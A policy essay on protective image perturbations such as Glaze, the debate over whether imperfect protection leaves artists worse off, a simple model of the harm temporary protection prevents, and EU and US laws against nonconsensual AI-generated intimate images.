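**A company that trains models** has the strongest technical position. It can generate its own protected examples, choose the training method and check the result on clean pictures. But it is also identifiable and has money to lose, so it is easier to pursue legally than an anonymous person with a graphics card. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content and to respect machine-readable copyright reservations.

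### The dispute over imperfect protection

Hönig and colleagues, who broke Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with ready-made tools, argue that weak protection can be worse than none. An artist who trusts it may publish work they would otherwise have kept private, which a forger can then copy. The protections also visibly degrade the art, even when they fail. Hönig and colleagues think developers of such widely publicised tools should give users very strong grounds for confidence, and they hope artists will get better non-technical protection.

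The Glaze team replied that artists suffer real harm every day, and that a tool can prevent much of that harm even if someone eventually breaks it. The team summarizes the paper as claiming that imperfect protection is worse than none. That overstates the paper, which warns that insecure tools may leave artists worse off but doesn't say they always do. The team also presents Glaze as a stopgap while longer-term legal and regulatory efforts develop.

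This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much responsibility developers have for users who misunderstand a tool, but much of it depends on facts that nobody has established.

Glaze's benefit depends partly on how hard forgers try. If most of them only run an ordinary fine-tuning script, Glaze can still prevent some harm, though less than its developers first reported. If most try several methods, or if one skilled person offers to remove the protection from images for the rest, the benefit could be close to zero.

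Another question is whether artists publish more because of the tools. Artists like Zakuga, who makes a living from book covers and game art, have to show their work to get hired. Putting art behind a login page would keep out some scrapers, but it would also limit the audience, as Scientific American points out. Many professionals would therefore probably publish even without Glaze. The worry about false security seems more serious for people who can easily keep a picture private, such as parents deciding whether to post photos of their children. It would help to survey users about what they would have posted without the tool, though they may not know.

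The two teams also differ on what users understand. The Glaze team believes most or all artists know this is a continuing battle. On its website, the team warns that the tool's protection isn't permanent. But the same page says that taking a screenshot, compressing a picture or adding noise doesn't break Glaze, and its list of known attacks omits BridgePure and LightShed. An artist who relied on that page in late 2026 would have underestimated the risks.

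Finally, they disagree on how useful updates are. An update can't protect pictures that others have already saved, so it is most useful to artists who are just starting to publish or whose style is changing.

### How much harm a temporary protection prevents

Even a protection that works for only a few months can prevent most of the harm if the harm comes early. The share of harm it prevents is

p = s × H(T) / H(total)

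where s is the share of attackers it stops, T is how long it lasts, and H(T) is the harm that misuse of an unprotected picture would cause during that time.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a protection stops 60% of attackers for three months and then fails completely. If the harm halves each month, 87.5% of it falls in the first three months (1 − ½³), and the protection prevents 60% of that, or 52.5% of the total. If the harm is constant over ten years, the first three months account for 2.5% of it, and the same protection prevents 1.5% of the total.

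The next step is to subtract the harm from pictures that the owner published only because they trusted the tool. If the owner publishes a fraction g more pictures than they otherwise would have, total harm compared with using no tool is

(1 + g) × (1 − p)

This assumes that the extra pictures are as easy to misuse as the others and would have caused no harm if kept private. For an owner who would have posted 100 pictures and now posts 120, g is 0.2.

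| How harm develops | Harm prevented per picture | Net effect with 20 extra pictures | Extra pictures that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every month | 52.5% | 43% less harm | About 110 |
| Halves every year | 9.5% | 8.5% more harm | About 10 |
| Constant for ten years | 1.5% | 18.2% more harm | 1 or 2 |

So both sides of the dispute can be right about different pictures. The owner would have to more than double what they publish before the tool did more harm than good if harm fades quickly, but only publish one or two more pictures per hundred if harm is constant. The calculation leaves out the benefits of publishing, so an artist might reasonably accept more total harm in return for more commissions.

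It also treats all attackers as equally harmful. Protection is more likely to stop people who give up easily, and the 40% who get through may include the blackmailers. In that case, stopping 60% of attackers prevents less than 60% of the harm during the protected period.

The result changes even more if a single success does most of the damage. If five people independently try to misuse the same photo and each has a 60% chance of being stopped, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that people often post nudified pictures publicly to humiliate the person shown and attract other users. Once one fake is public, stopping the other four people helps the victim much less.

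Some attackers may also wait. The formula counts harm in the first three months as prevented, but an attacker who was stopped and kept a copy of the image could do the same harm in month four. The delay can still help a victim if it lasts until after an election, a court case or the end of a school year.

How quickly harm fades is again a matter of judgement. A fake meant to embarrass someone during a quarrel or a news event probably does most of its damage early. But a face in a recognition archive can identify the person for many years, and an artist's style can stay valuable for a whole career. Temporary protection therefore makes most sense for a new picture that the owner would publish anyway, that has no unprotected copies in circulation, and whose misuse would matter mainly in the weeks after publication. The effort also has to be reasonable. Zakuga says cloaking a single artwork can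 take hours and calls the visible changes a "necessary sacrifice".

### What the law adds

Unlike perturbations, which alter the image, two recent laws target the services that make or spread sexual fakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban nudification systems, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies may not offer an AI system intended to make realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They also may not offer a general system that predictably produces such material if it lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards must account for foreseeable workarounds that don't require significant technical changes to the system. The regulation also prohibits deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, from using any system to make such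 material.

Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps on their services. But nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act.

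Open-weight models will be harder to control than websites. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the test, seven of the tools undressed a woman in an image in response to a plain request. Regulators can press the site to remove such a tool, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

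The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), this includes AI-generated images that a reasonable viewer couldn't distinguish from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. It sent warning letters to a dozen companies the day after the rule took effect, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), and has since asked people to report platforms that miss the deadline.

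Neither law covers style mimicry, face recognition or nonsexual fakes. The Glaze team's stopgap argument depends mainly on copyright law, where progress has been slow. Some lawsuits over training on scraped pictures date from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues reported in August 2026 that several cases were still pending. Noisy upscaling had by then been public for more than two years, so art cloaked with the first version of Glaze lost its protection before the law was settled.

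Temporary protection is worth more if effective law arrives soon. Suppose harm would have been constant for ten years, but enforcement cuts it by 80% after the first year. Total harm falls from 120 months' worth to 33.6, so the three-month protection prevents 5.4% of the total instead of 1.5%.

Neither law does much about stored copies. People often make sexual fakes from ordinary portraits, and the removal rule doesn't require anyone to delete those portraits from their own computer. Someone can also save a fake before the platform removes it and share it elsewhere. Many of the pictures in the Telegram groups that AI Forensics studied had come from TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat, according to The Star's *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram* (2026). An attacker who still has the original portrait can also make a new fake with a later model. Because the new fake isn't an identical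 copy, the victim may have to find it and send another request, which starts a new 48-hour period.
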